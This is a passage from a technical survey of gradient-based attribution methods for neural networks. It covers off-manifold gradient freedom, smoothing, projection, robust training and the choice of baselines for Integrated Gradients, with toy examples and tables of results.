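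Flatness can also vary while the output surface stays the same, as in the rescaling trick of Dinh and colleagues. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) gives a cleaner example, using networks whose layers only multiply by matrices. In the paper's setting, all the best solutions compute the same function and so have identical input gradients, but some are flatter than others.

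The evidence that flat minima lead to more stable attributions is therefore weak and indirect, but a direct test would take little compute. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that searches for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* that using it for only the last few passes over the data gives minima about as flat as using it throughout. Researchers could finish training the same network with and without this method and compare the heatmaps.

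Weight decay has better support, since Dombrowski and colleagues measured its effect on heatmaps directly. But it works by shrinking the weights, which limits the second derivatives with respect to the input whether or not the minimum is flat.

### Explaining a function that nobody deployed

Smoothing the explanation after training means the heatmap may explain a different model from the deployed one, which makes its predictions without smoothing. Wang and colleagues prove that the SmoothGrad average is exactly the gradient of the model's output after blurring with Gaussian noise. Softplus smoothing explains a network with the original weights but different units.

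The difference can matter even for a tiny ripple. Suppose a system answers "yes" when $x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000x_2)$ is above 0.5, and $x_1$ is fixed at 0.495. The answer then depends entirely on $x_2$, and it is "yes" for about a third of its values. Blurring with a standard deviation of 0.005 makes the output almost exactly 0.495 for every $x_2$, so the blurred system always answers "no". The smoothed heatmap therefore gives $x_2$ a score near zero, even though only $x_2$ can change the original system's answer.

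For larger changes, though, the plain gradient is misleading. With a gradient of 10, raising $x_2$ by 0.1 should raise the output by 1, but no change to $x_2$ can move the output by more than 0.02. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad as giving clearer maps but slightly less precise local attributions. The loss of precision depends on the noise level, so a smoothed heatmap should come with its value of $\sigma$ or $\beta$. Checking that the smoothed model gives the same prediction as the original is also useful, because otherwise the heatmap explains a decision that the deployed model did not make.

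Another option is to deploy the smoothed model. Srinivas and colleagues mention randomised smoothing, which makes an existing classifier smoother but requires running the network on many noisy copies of the input for each prediction. Training a network for low curvature avoids these repeated runs, and the network being explained is still the one deployed. However, this doesn't help explain a high-curvature network already in use, because the retrained network may rely on different features. Researchers working on language models have tried keeping the original network and adding second derivatives to the attribution scores.

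## Training leaves some gradients free

The repairs so far take a model's gradients as given and change where to measure them or how to average them. Another group of researchers thinks the problem starts in training, which fixes a model's outputs on its data but leaves some of its gradients unconstrained.

### Two thermometers that always agree

Suppose two thermometers hang side by side and always show the same temperature, so every training example has $x_1 = x_2$. The model has to output that temperature. Any function of the form

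$$f_K(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + K(x_1 - x_2)$$

does so perfectly, whatever the value of $K$, because the bracket is zero on every example. More data of the same kind cannot tell these functions apart, but their gradient is $(1+K, -K)$. At the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the plain gradient, gradient times input and IG all return those two numbers as scores.

| $K$ | The model computes | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
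|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| −1/2 | the average of the two | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | 11 | −10 |

None of the earlier repairs changes these scores. The function is linear, so its output never saturates, averaging the gradient over noise returns the same gradient, and every path gives the same scores. The straight path also stays on the data. The scores add up to 1 for every $K$, so they pass a completeness check.

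The scores do describe how each model responds when the thermometers disagree. If the first thermometer drifts to 1.1 while the second stays at 1, the model with $K = 10$ outputs 2.1 and the model with $K = 0$ outputs 1.1. But the training data contain no such case, and researchers disagree about whether an explanation should reflect a model's behavior on such inputs.

The thermometer data leave one of two directions free, and photographs leave thousands free. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves in general that two models can agree everywhere on a data manifold while their gradients differ almost arbitrarily in the directions that point off it.

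### A term that every logit shares

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, describe a different freedom, which would remain even if the training data covered every possible input. It comes from the softmax formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^{g(x)}$, so no probability changes, but the gradient of every logit changes by $\nabla g$.

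Suppose the logit for "cat" is $2x_1$ and the logit for "dog" is 0. Adding $5x_2$ to both changes the gradient of the cat logit from $(2,0)$ to $(2,5)$. $x_2$ now ranks first in a heatmap of the cat logit, although it has no effect on either probability at any input.

This shift does not affect the gradient of a probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, therefore favour probabilities for methods that integrate along a path, such as IG. They say logits may work better for methods prone to vanishing gradients, because a probability close to 1 is nearly flat. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids both problems, since the shared term cancels and no softmax flattens the result. But the difference only explains why the network scores one class above another, such as "cat" above "dog".

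The shared term can also distort tests of heatmaps. Many tests delete pixels and record how far a logit falls, and that fall depends partly on $g$. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy instead.

### Reading logits as densities

If a logit's gradient can be almost anything, why do ordinary heatmaps so often resemble the object in the picture? Srinivas and Fleuret look for the answer in a second reading of the logits. Define a joint density over images and classes by

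$$p(x, y = i) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives back the softmax, so every classifier contains an implicit model of the images themselves. If the classes are equally common, the cat logit is the log-density of cat pictures plus a constant, and its gradient points towards pictures that are more typical of cats. In this reading, the shared term $g$ changes how common the model takes each picture to be overall, which classification training never checks directly.

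Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that heatmaps look sensible when this implicit density resembles the true one. They tested it with score matching, a way of fitting the gradient of a model's log-density to that of the data. The data's gradient is unknown, but integration by parts removes it from the objective, which for class $i$ becomes the average over real images of

$$\mathrm{trace}\big(\nabla^2 z_i(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla z_i(x)\|^2$$

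The trace is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each pixel. Minimising it encourages the logit to peak at real images, while the other term penalises steep slopes there. Computing the trace exactly would take too much computation, so they estimated it from the change in the logit when they added noise to the image, which takes one extra forward pass. A small penalty on the square of this term stops it from falling towards minus infinity as the peaks at the training images sharpen.

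Srinivas and Fleuret trained four 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The first had ordinary training, the second had score matching, the third had "anti-score-matching", which encourages a higher trace and so a worse density, and the fourth had only a penalty on the length of the gradient. To judge the implicit densities, they generated images by starting from random inputs and following each network's logit gradient uphill. They then tested whether a separately trained classifier could recognise the intended class in these images.

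| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9 | 16.4 |
| Score matching | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 76.6 | 80.1 |

The heatmaps changed in the same direction. Anti-score-matching gave the noisiest maps, while score matching and the gradient penalty gave maps that resembled the objects more closely than the ordinary network's did. These two methods also did best when the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring pixels with the image's mean value and checked whether accuracy held up.

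The experiment does not isolate the effect of the density. Score matching includes a penalty on gradient length, and training with that penalty alone produced the most recognisable images, with a smaller loss of accuracy. The ordinary network also modelled density poorly in one respect, because it gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. Srinivas and Fleuret only conjecture that ordinary training aligns the density by accident. They suggest that stochastic gradient descent may itself act as a mild gradient penalty.

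In another test, they used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's input. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified the pixels that were unimportant to the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. These gradients evidently carry information about the photographs, such as where the object is, that is useful for more than one classifier. A map can therefore do well on this test without revealing much about how a particular network classifies images.

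Even if a logit were the exact log-density of its class, its gradient would not be a good explanation. If every cat and dog in a collection sits on grass, unnatural grass makes a picture less typical of both classes. The gradient of the exact log-density for cats would therefore respond to the grass, even though the grass does not help tell cats from dogs.

### How much of a heatmap lies along the data

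Bordt and colleagues measure the problem directly. They project an attribution $E$ onto the tangent space and compute the share of its length that survives:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\|\mathrm{proj}\,E\|}{\|E\|}$$

The thermometer data have a single tangent direction, $(1,1)$. The share of $f_K$'s gradient along this direction is 1 for $K = -1/2$, 0.71 for $K = 0$ and 0.05 for $K = 10$. The baseline for comparison is a random direction's share, which is about $\sqrt{k/d}$ for data with $k$ tangent directions in $d$ dimensions.

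The measurement requires a known tangent space, and the tangent space of real photographs is unknown. Bordt and colleagues therefore used autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a short list of numbers and then decode the list back into an image. For their simplest dataset, they sampled new lists, decoded them into digits and trained a classifier on those digits. The derivatives of the decoder with respect to the list give the exact tangent space. For colour photographs and medical images, short lists do not produce realistic new samples, so the team passed existing images through an autoencoder and used the reconstructions.

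| Dataset | Pixel values | Manifold dimensions | Chance level | Method with the highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 32 by 32 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.10 | Gradient times input |
| The same digits, 256 by 256 | 65,536 | 10 | 0.012 | – |
| Letters and digits | 16,384 | – | – | SmoothGrad |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | 144 | 0.22 | Gradient times input |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 57,344 | 7,168 | 0.35 | SmoothGrad |
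| Retinal scans (diabetic eye disease) | 150,528 | 6,272 | 0.20 | SmoothGrad |

On all six datasets, the plain gradient's share was above chance but smaller than those of the other three methods tested, IG, SmoothGrad and gradient times input. For the X-rays, Bordt and colleagues state a chance level of 0.20, but the dimensions they give imply 0.35, so the lead over chance may be smaller there than they suggest. Enlarging the digits to 256 by 256 pixels lowered every method's share, even though the manifold kept its shape.

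On the small digits, the average share was 0.31 for the gradient and 0.40 for gradient times input. Because the share is a ratio of lengths, it overstates the alignment. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to the gradient's squared length, so a share of 0.31 leaves about 90 per cent of that total outside the tangent space.

The two parts of a heatmap also look different. For a handwritten 3, the tangent part can show negative scores where extra strokes would turn the digit into an 8, while the remainder is a scatter of unrelated spots. Bordt and colleagues asked 30 students, most with no machine learning experience, to compare such images without telling them what the images were.

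| Comparison | Decisions | Chose the first | Chose the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: gradient (share 0.27) or gradient times input (0.43), which better highlights the object? | 300 | 36 | 217 | 47 |
| Digits: part outside the tangent space (0) or part inside (1), which is more structured? | 600 | 0 | 580 | 20 |
| Digits: attribution with the lower share (0.32) or the higher (0.38), which is more structured? | 600 | 143 | 315 | 142 |

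The students clearly preferred the better-aligned images, but none of the questions were about what the classifier had used. The 580 to 0 result was also almost certain in advance, because even a random direction in the tangent space looks structured. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge this and propose alignment as a necessary but not sufficient condition for an explanation. An attribution must also depend on the model, and a random tangent direction does not.

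Another of their tests shows how easily a benchmark can miss that distinction. The remove-and-retrain benchmark deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every image, trains a new network on what is left, and rates an attribution method higher the more accuracy falls. On the small digits, scoring each pixel by how far it lies along the tangent space beat every attribution method, even though those scores don't depend on the classifier.

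### Perfect accuracy with misaligned gradients

Bordt and colleagues prove that a network can be accurate without its gradients aligning with the data. In a simplified version of their construction, the data lie on the outline of a square, and each point is labelled by whether it is in the left or the right half. The classifier that separates the halves by the widest margin uses only the horizontal position $x_1$, so its gradient is horizontal everywhere. The gradient therefore lies along the data on the top and bottom sides of the square, but at right angles to them on the left and right sides. Their theorem provides such a loop in any number of dimensions above one, along with a two-layer ReLU classifier that makes no errors. The classifier's gradient lies in the tangent space for more than 49 per cent of the data and at right angles to it for more than another 49 per cent.

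The example also counts against alignment as a necessary condition. For a runner on the left side of the track, the gradient gives all the credit to $x_1$, the feature that determines the label. This attribution has a share of zero, so the proposed criterion rejects it.

### Projecting the gradient onto the data

Anders and colleagues suggest removing the part of the gradient that training leaves free. They replace $\nabla F(x)$ with $P\,\nabla F(x)$, where $P$ is the matrix that projects onto the manifold's tangent space at $x$. Two models that agree everywhere on the manifold also have the same slopes along it, so their projected gradients are identical. For the thermometers, the projected gradient is $(1/2, 1/2)$ whatever the value of $K$.

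The matrix has to be estimated. One method finds an image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fits a flat surface through them, which works if the neighbours are slight variations of the image. Anders and colleagues used it for handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which were too sparse for this method, they trained an autoencoder and took the directions in which its decoder responds most strongly. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for a dataset the size of ImageNet. In their experiments, projected heatmaps were less noisy than unprojected ones and much more alike for models with nearly equal outputs.

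Projection achieves this by discarding differences between models. The thermometer model with $K = 0$ ignores $x_2$, yet projection gives $x_2$ half the credit, which violates the dummy axiom. The model with $K = 10$ would make large errors if one thermometer drifted, but the projected scores don't show this. For a runner on the left side of the square track, the projected gradient is zero because no small step along the track changes the output. The zero correctly describes those small steps, but as an explanation of the label it omits the only feature that matters.

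The result also depends on units. Suppose the second thermometer reads in tenths of a degree, so it shows 10 when the first shows 1. The tangent direction becomes $(1, 10)$ and the projected gradient becomes $(1/101, 10/101)$. Multiplying by the input gives scores of 0.01 and 0.99 instead of one half each, although only one instrument's scale has changed. IG scores do not change with the units. The problem is more serious for tables of mixed measurements than for images, because pixels share a common scale.

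### Training that flattens the free directions

One can also train a network so that less of its gradient needs to be discarded afterwards. In the thermometer example, penalising the gradient's length does this. The squared length for $f_K$ is $(1+K)^2 + K^2$, which is smallest at $K = -1/2$, so even a tiny penalty makes the model average the two readings.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain why a penalty that treats all directions alike shrinks the gradient unevenly. The squared length of the gradient is the sum of a part along the manifold and a part off it. Shrinking the part along the manifold raises the classification loss, because it makes the classes harder to tell apart, but shrinking the other part does not. They also prove that, for very small random noise, the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies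 off the manifold equals the average squared change in output from the off-manifold part of the noise divided by the average squared change from all of it. The proof uses only a first-order approximation, in which the average squared change is proportional to the squared gradient.

One study tested four kinds of robust training on CIFAR-10, including gradient penalties, training on noisy images and adversarial training. With little or no such training, the networks responded more strongly to changes off the data manifold than to equally large changes along it. Stronger training reduced the response to off-manifold changes but at first left the response along the manifold about the same. Beyond a certain strength, the response along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

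The thermometer example has the same turning point. With squared error, a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared gradient length, and readings whose average square is 1, each thermometer gets a weight of $1/(2+\lambda)$. For $\lambda = 0.01$, the weights are almost exactly one half. For $\lambda = 2$, they are a quarter, and the model outputs half the true temperature.

Srinivas and colleagues also compared the gradients with those of a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise. The two were most alike at intermediate strengths, where the networks were still accurate but had become insensitive to off-manifold changes. On the small digits, Bordt and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the share of the gradient in the tangent space from 0.31 to 0.68, more than any method applied after training, but about 54 per cent of the gradient's squared length remained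 outside that space.

Lying on the manifold is still too weak a requirement when a picture contains irrelevant objects, because those can vary realistically too. Srinivas and colleagues therefore separate the signal, the part of the image that carries information about the class, from the distractor. They show that the best possible classifier has no gradient on the distractor:

$$\nabla \log p(y = i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y = i) - \sum_j p(y = j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid y = j)$$

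The distractor adds the same amount to the log-density of every class, so it cancels in the class probabilities, as $g$ does. The grass under the cats and dogs appears in the gradient of each class's density but not in the gradient of the probability.

Trained networks come closer to this ideal when they are robust. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) uses images that pair a digit with an uninformative square patch. The gradients of ordinary networks marked both, while those of adversarially trained networks marked only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients of ordinary networks also marked only the digit, so whether they marked the patch depended on the dataset. In a similar test with the letter "A" as the distractor, Srinivas and colleagues found that even an ordinary network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit,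 and that adversarial training widened the gap considerably.

Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, restrict training noise to the tangent space or to the manifold itself, and find that this helps networks generalise when the manifold is highly curved. For attribution, the restriction removes the benefit of noise, because noise that moves both thermometers together has the same effect on the loss whether $K$ is 0 or 10, whereas independent noise on each one penalises large values of $K$. Training can also reward alignment explicitly, but *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) links better alignment to a greater risk of exposing private training data.

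### Does ordinary training avoid the extremes?

One could object that real training rarely ends at $K = 10$, and for the linear thermometer model this is correct. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of a training input, and every input points along $(1,1)$, so the difference between the two weights never changes. If the initial weights are $a$ and $b$, training ends at $K = (a - b - 1)/2$. Starting from zero gives $K = -1/2$, the same value that a gradient penalty produces. With random initial weights of variance 1/2, a common choice for two inputs, $K$ is usually between −1.5 and 0.5, and reaching 10 would require an initial difference $a - b$ that is 21 standard deviations from its mean.

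The same argument is less comforting in high dimensions, where many small leftovers add up. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study networks with $m$ hidden units and $d$ inputs, in which only the first layer learns. The data lie in a flat subspace that misses $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions. In the missing directions, the weights keep their random initial values. If $k$ units are active at an input, the part of the gradient outside the subspace has, with high probability, a length of at least

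$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

With half the units active and 90 per cent of the dimensions missing, the gradient that training leaves free has a size of 0.47, however large $d$ is. By comparison, an output of 5 at an input of length 100 requires a slope of only 0.05 in the direction of that input. The free gradients are random, but they can still dominate a heatmap.

Common training choices reduce these leftover gradients. Melamed and colleagues show that starting with weights a tenth as large makes the leftover gradient a tenth as large. Weight decay multiplies the leftover weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, about 8 per cent of the initial values remain after 50,000 steps. These results cover two-layer networks whose data lie in a flat subspace. On a curved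 manifold, a direction that is off the data at one image may lie along the data at another, so training does affect the corresponding weights. Melamed and colleagues leave that case open.

Weight decay also limits the term that all logits share. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) shows that, for each unit feeding the final layer, the sum of its weights to all the classes shrinks exponentially towards zero under weight decay. Once these sums vanish, the average logit no longer varies with the input, so the probabilities determine each logit up to a constant. This removes the freedom that Srinivas and Fleuret describe. Without weight decay, the sums may not vanish, but subtracting the average logit before taking the gradient removes the shared term from any classifier with almost no extra computation.

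Measurements on trained networks support a weaker version of the reply for directions off the manifold. Bordt and colleagues tracked how much of the gradient lay in the tangent space while a network learned the small digits. This share started at the chance level and rose quickly in the early steps, so training favours directions along the data. It then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely, though adversarial training prevented the decline. Ordinary training may seldom produce a value near $K = 10$, but most of the finished network's gradient still lay in directions in which the digits never vary.

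## Comparing with realistic inputs

Projection and robust training deal with the gradient at the input. IG also uses gradients along a path from a baseline, and the images on that path are often less like the training data than the input photograph is. Some researchers therefore want the baseline and every point on the path to look like the training data.

### Dark objects on a black baseline

Suppose a model detects jets from two pixels, one on the jet ($x_1$) and one on the sky ($x_2$), and its logit is $x_2 - x_1$. A black jet on a white sky is the input $(0,1)$, with a logit of 1. The gradient is $(-1, 1)$ everywhere, so the scores for this input depend on the baseline but not on the path from it.

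| Baseline | Score of jet pixel | Score of sky pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black, $(0,0)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Grey, $(0.5,0.5)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White, $(1,1)$ | 1 | 0 |

The logit is 0 for all three baselines, so each meets the recommendation that the baseline's output be close to zero. Each pair of scores also passes the completeness check. With the black baseline, the jet pixel scores zero because the factor $x_1 - x_1'$ is zero, even though brightening that pixel would lower the logit.

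In Salek and Enguehard's photograph of black jets, IG likewise leaves the jets unmarked and puts stray marks just outside their outlines. On skin photographs, this could mislead a doctor. The 2020 paper *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* rejects the black baseline for such photographs because melanomas tend to be dark and their pixels would receive no importance.

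Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline because it contains no objects and gives a low output. They argue that a picture of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero, but the attributions would then reflect the microscope as well. They concede that random noise would also qualify, but expect black to show edges more cleanly.

With a white baseline, white pixels get no attribution instead of black ones. Another option gives each pixel the colour farthest from its own, so that no pixel matches its baseline. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that the resulting image contains the object's outline, which a baseline is supposed to leave out. An all-zero baseline may not be black if the inputs have been rescaled. Tan rescales handwritten digits so that black is −0.42 and white is 2.82, which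 makes zero a dark grey, 13 per cent of the way to white.

The choice of baseline also matters for ordinary photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares baselines on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet18, using DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score. IG scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. With the all-zero baseline, Guided IG scored 0.254 and the paper's own path, which adds coarse structure before fine detail, scored 0.345. Changing the path can help as much as changing the baseline.

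### Averaging over real images

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid relying on one baseline. Their method, expected gradients, averages IG scores over baselines from the data distribution $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

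A program picks a random training image and a random point on the line from it to the input, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it by the difference between the two images. It repeats this many times and averages the results, so it doesn't have to compute gradients along the whole path from any single training image. The scores sum to the output at the input minus the average output over the data.

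Expected gradients beat IG on 17 of 18 benchmarks with synthetic data, typically by about 2 per cent. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00007, but their calculation treats 18 closely related measures as independent.

Averaging can hide differences between individual comparisons. If half the pictures in a collection show an empty white sky and half show black jets, a black jet pixel scores 1 against each empty sky and 0 against every other jet, for an average of 0.5. Scores can also cancel completely. A grey jet pixel of brightness 0.5 scores −0.5 against a black pixel and 0.5 against a white one, so its average is zero if both are equally common. For any linear model, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times its difference from the average, so a pixel of average brightness scores zero, just as a black pixel does against a black baseline. Reporting the spread of scores over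 the baselines would reveal this cancellation.

With a single average baseline, IG also gives little importance to features whose values are close to the average. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* applies IG to the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection, with the system's mean state as the baseline. All three variables receive little importance when the system is near the centre of the region it moves through. The mean can also be unrealistic, like the picture of two faint hearts, and Sarpong and Commey warn that it may be highly atypical even when it lies near the data.

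Choosing baselines from a different class than the input reduces the dilution. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) does this for models that classify microscope slides. In that setting, random patches may belong to the same class as the input, and the dataset mean tends to favour the most common class. For a slide with a tumour, the method draws its baseline patches from slides without one. In the jet example, comparing only with empty skies restores the jet pixel's score to 1.

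### A baseline that leaves the model undecided

Tan argues that most baselines are uninformative to people or in relation to a dataset, but not necessarily to the model. To a classifier that separates black images from white ones, for example, a black image is highly informative. Tan therefore chooses the input that maximises the entropy of the predicted class probabilities $p_c$:

$$x' = \arg\max_x \Big( -\sum_c p_c(x) \log p_c(x) \Big)$$

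Entropy is highest when the model gives all classes equal probability. Gradient ascent on the input finds a baseline that maximizes this entropy, and it only needs to run once per model because the same baseline is used for every image.

Tan first tested the idea on small tables in which only certain features determined the label. Tan set the baseline for all features to a single value, tried different values, and found that IG came closest to the correct scores near the value with the highest entropy. This roughly held for two networks trained on handwritten digits. For two more networks, whose entropy peaked far from zero, the best baseline shifted in the same direction but matched the peak less closely. The digits have no known correct scores, so Tan used a combination of other attribution methods as the standard. The digit results therefore show agreement between methods more than accuracy.

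Maximum entropy often doesn't determine a single baseline. In the jet example, if the only alternative class has a logit of 0, the black, grey and white baselines all maximise entropy by giving each class a probability of one half, but they produce jet pixel scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The definition also doesn't require the baseline to resemble data. *FRInGe* also aims for a uniform prediction but starts its search from the photograph, so its reference differs from image to image.

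### A healthy version of the same patient

Zero often has a clinical meaning in medical data. A manometry recording maps the pressure in the oesophagus during a swallow, and a lack of pressure can be the disorder. In a chest X-ray, a collapsed lung can leave a dark region. A black baseline matches the input in these places, so IG assigns them little or no attribution.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, propose three requirements for a medical baseline: the classifier should detect no evidence of the disease in it, it should be a plausible scan, and it should stay close to the patient's own scan. The natural candidate is a counterfactual, the scan the same patient would have had without the disease. That scan doesn't exist, so they generate it in two ways.

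One method uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which represents an image as a list of numbers called the latent code. A search adjusts the patient's code until the classifier is 99 per cent confident that the decoded image is healthy, or until it reaches 50 steps. The other method uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the scan and then removes it while steering towards the healthy class. This method doesn't use the classifier. A final step moves pixels that changed only slightly back towards their original values.

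Geiger and colleagues prove that a perfect counterfactual gives every pixel outside the diseased area a score of zero. This is because the factor $x_i - x_i'$, which also hid the black jet, is zero wherever the two scans agree. Healthy tissue therefore disappears from the map, regardless of how the classifier uses it.

They also bound the error from an imperfect baseline $b$. If $x^*$ is the perfect counterfactual, $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes and $G$ limits the size of its entries, then

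$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x; b) - \mathrm{IG}(x; x^*)\| \le \Big(\tfrac{L}{2}\|x - x^*\| + G\Big)\,\|b - x^*\|$$

A closer baseline has a smaller upper bound on its error, although its actual error may be larger than that of a more distant one. On a highly curved surface, $L$ can be so large that the bound is of little use. Geiger and colleagues tested baselines directly by adding tumour-like shapes to healthy brain scans, so that the original scans were exact counterfactuals. The heatmaps were most accurate when the baseline was the original scan, less accurate when it was a generated scan, and least accurate when it was a black image.

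For real patients, they measured how much of each heatmap's attribution lay outside the region that specialists had marked. Lower is better.

| Baseline | Manometry (80 recordings) | Chest X-ray (263) | Brain MRI (277) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred scan | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Expected gradients, 50 training scans | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| One random healthy scan | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
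| Counterfactual from diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Counterfactual from VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The black-pixel effect explains much of this pattern. The gain over zeros is largest for manometry, where low values can indicate disease. It is smaller for the brain scans, where tumours mostly appear bright and black was already the best standard baseline. A random healthy scan did worse than the counterfactuals on all three datasets, probably because it also differs from the patient's scan in anatomy.

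The chest X-rays should have benefited too, since a collapsed lung appears dark, but the generated X-rays were poor. Geiger and colleagues compared groups of scans by the classifier's internal features, using a distance that is 0 for identical groups. The distance from healthy X-rays was 414 for diseased X-rays and still 388 for the VAE's "healthy" ones. For the brain scans, the VAE reduced the distance from 1,240 to 291.

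Even with the best baseline, between 60 and 85 per cent of the attribution lay outside the marked region. This may not be an error, since a classifier may use other parts of a scan. To test this, Geiger and colleagues deleted all attribution outside the region from the black-baseline map, then removed the highest-scoring pixels from the scan. The cleaned map did not reliably produce the fastest drop in the classifier's confidence. They conclude that the classifier may use other areas or that removing pixels may distort the test, but they cannot tell which. The table therefore shows that counterfactual baselines shift attribution towards the disease, but it does not establish what the classifier used.

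### Choosing the baseline by the question

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the search for a neutral baseline. They point out that an object detector returns boxes and class scores even for a black image, so a baseline input rarely makes every output zero. They allow any input as the baseline, as long as the reader takes the attribution scores to explain the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* also treats an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes the question explicit.

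On this reading, all three rows of the jet table are correct, but for different questions. Someone who wants to know why the model detected a jet should compare the picture with an empty sky. Cui and Fan prefer an all-zero image by default because, they argue, people and models both perceive an image through its pixel values. That default still gives the black jet a score of zero. Cui and Fan also judge explanations by how closely the scores add up to the change in output, but all three rows pass that test.

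Cui and Fan's rule is more useful for explanations that start from a network's intermediate layer. Many methods use a layer of zeros as the baseline there, but there may be no image that produces those activations. Cui and Fan choose a baseline image and use the activations it produces, so the comparison is always between two real inputs.

### Halfway images

A realistic baseline does not guarantee a realistic path. One tenth of the way from a black image to a photograph, no pixel is brighter than 26 out of 255. A camera would normally lengthen the exposure rather than record such a dark picture, and a real night scene usually has some bright lights. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) add in *Manifold Integrated Gradients* that the straight line scales every pixel by the same factor, as though pixels varied independently, whereas in real pictures the pixels of an edge or a nose change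 together.

Sarpong and Commey explain that the model is extrapolating in the early part of such a path, so training does not constrain its gradients there. Much of the output change can happen in that part, as Miglani and colleagues measured for Inception-v3.

In medical data, dimming can also change the diagnosis. A manometry recording at half brightness represents a swallow with half the pressure. The dataset's classes are grades of contraction strength, so the path from black to a normal recording may pass through several disorders. A path from a healthy counterfactual avoids most of these problems because only the diseased area changes much and the halfway image shows a milder form of the disease.

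Other methods bend the path to follow a generative model. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes one, Latent Integrated Gradients, which generates a healthy image and moves between its latent code and that of the original image. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's total change. On a curved path, these scores may not add up to the change in output, because a pixel may change most where the gradient is far from its average.

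### Manifold IG

Zaher and colleagues keep the proper path integral. Manifold IG works as follows:

1. Train a VAE on the photographs, with plain black and white images added so that it can reproduce the usual baselines.
2. Pass every photograph through the VAE and train the classifier on the reconstructions.
3. Encode the baseline and the image to explain as latent codes.
4. Find the path $\gamma$ between the codes that minimises the energy below, where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of the decoder $g$.
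5. Decode the path into images, multiply each pixel's gradient by its change at every step, and add up the products.

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \gamma'(t)^{\top} J_g^{\top} J_g\, \gamma'(t)\, dt$$

The energy is small when neighbouring images on the decoded path differ little. Without the decoder, the path with the least energy would be the straight line between the two images. Because the decoder must produce every image on the path, a heart moves across the picture instead of fading out on one side and fading in on the other.

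However, no ordinary sequence of photographs leads from a black rectangle to a dog. In one example from Zaher and colleagues, the area around the dog's nose appears first and the rest follows. The change is smooth, but images of a partly formed dog are not realistic photographs either.

Tests of Manifold IG on pictures of pets and flowers measured maximum sensitivity and infidelity, both of which are better when lower. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution scores under small changes to the image. Infidelity is the squared error from using the scores to predict how the model's output responds to a change in the input.

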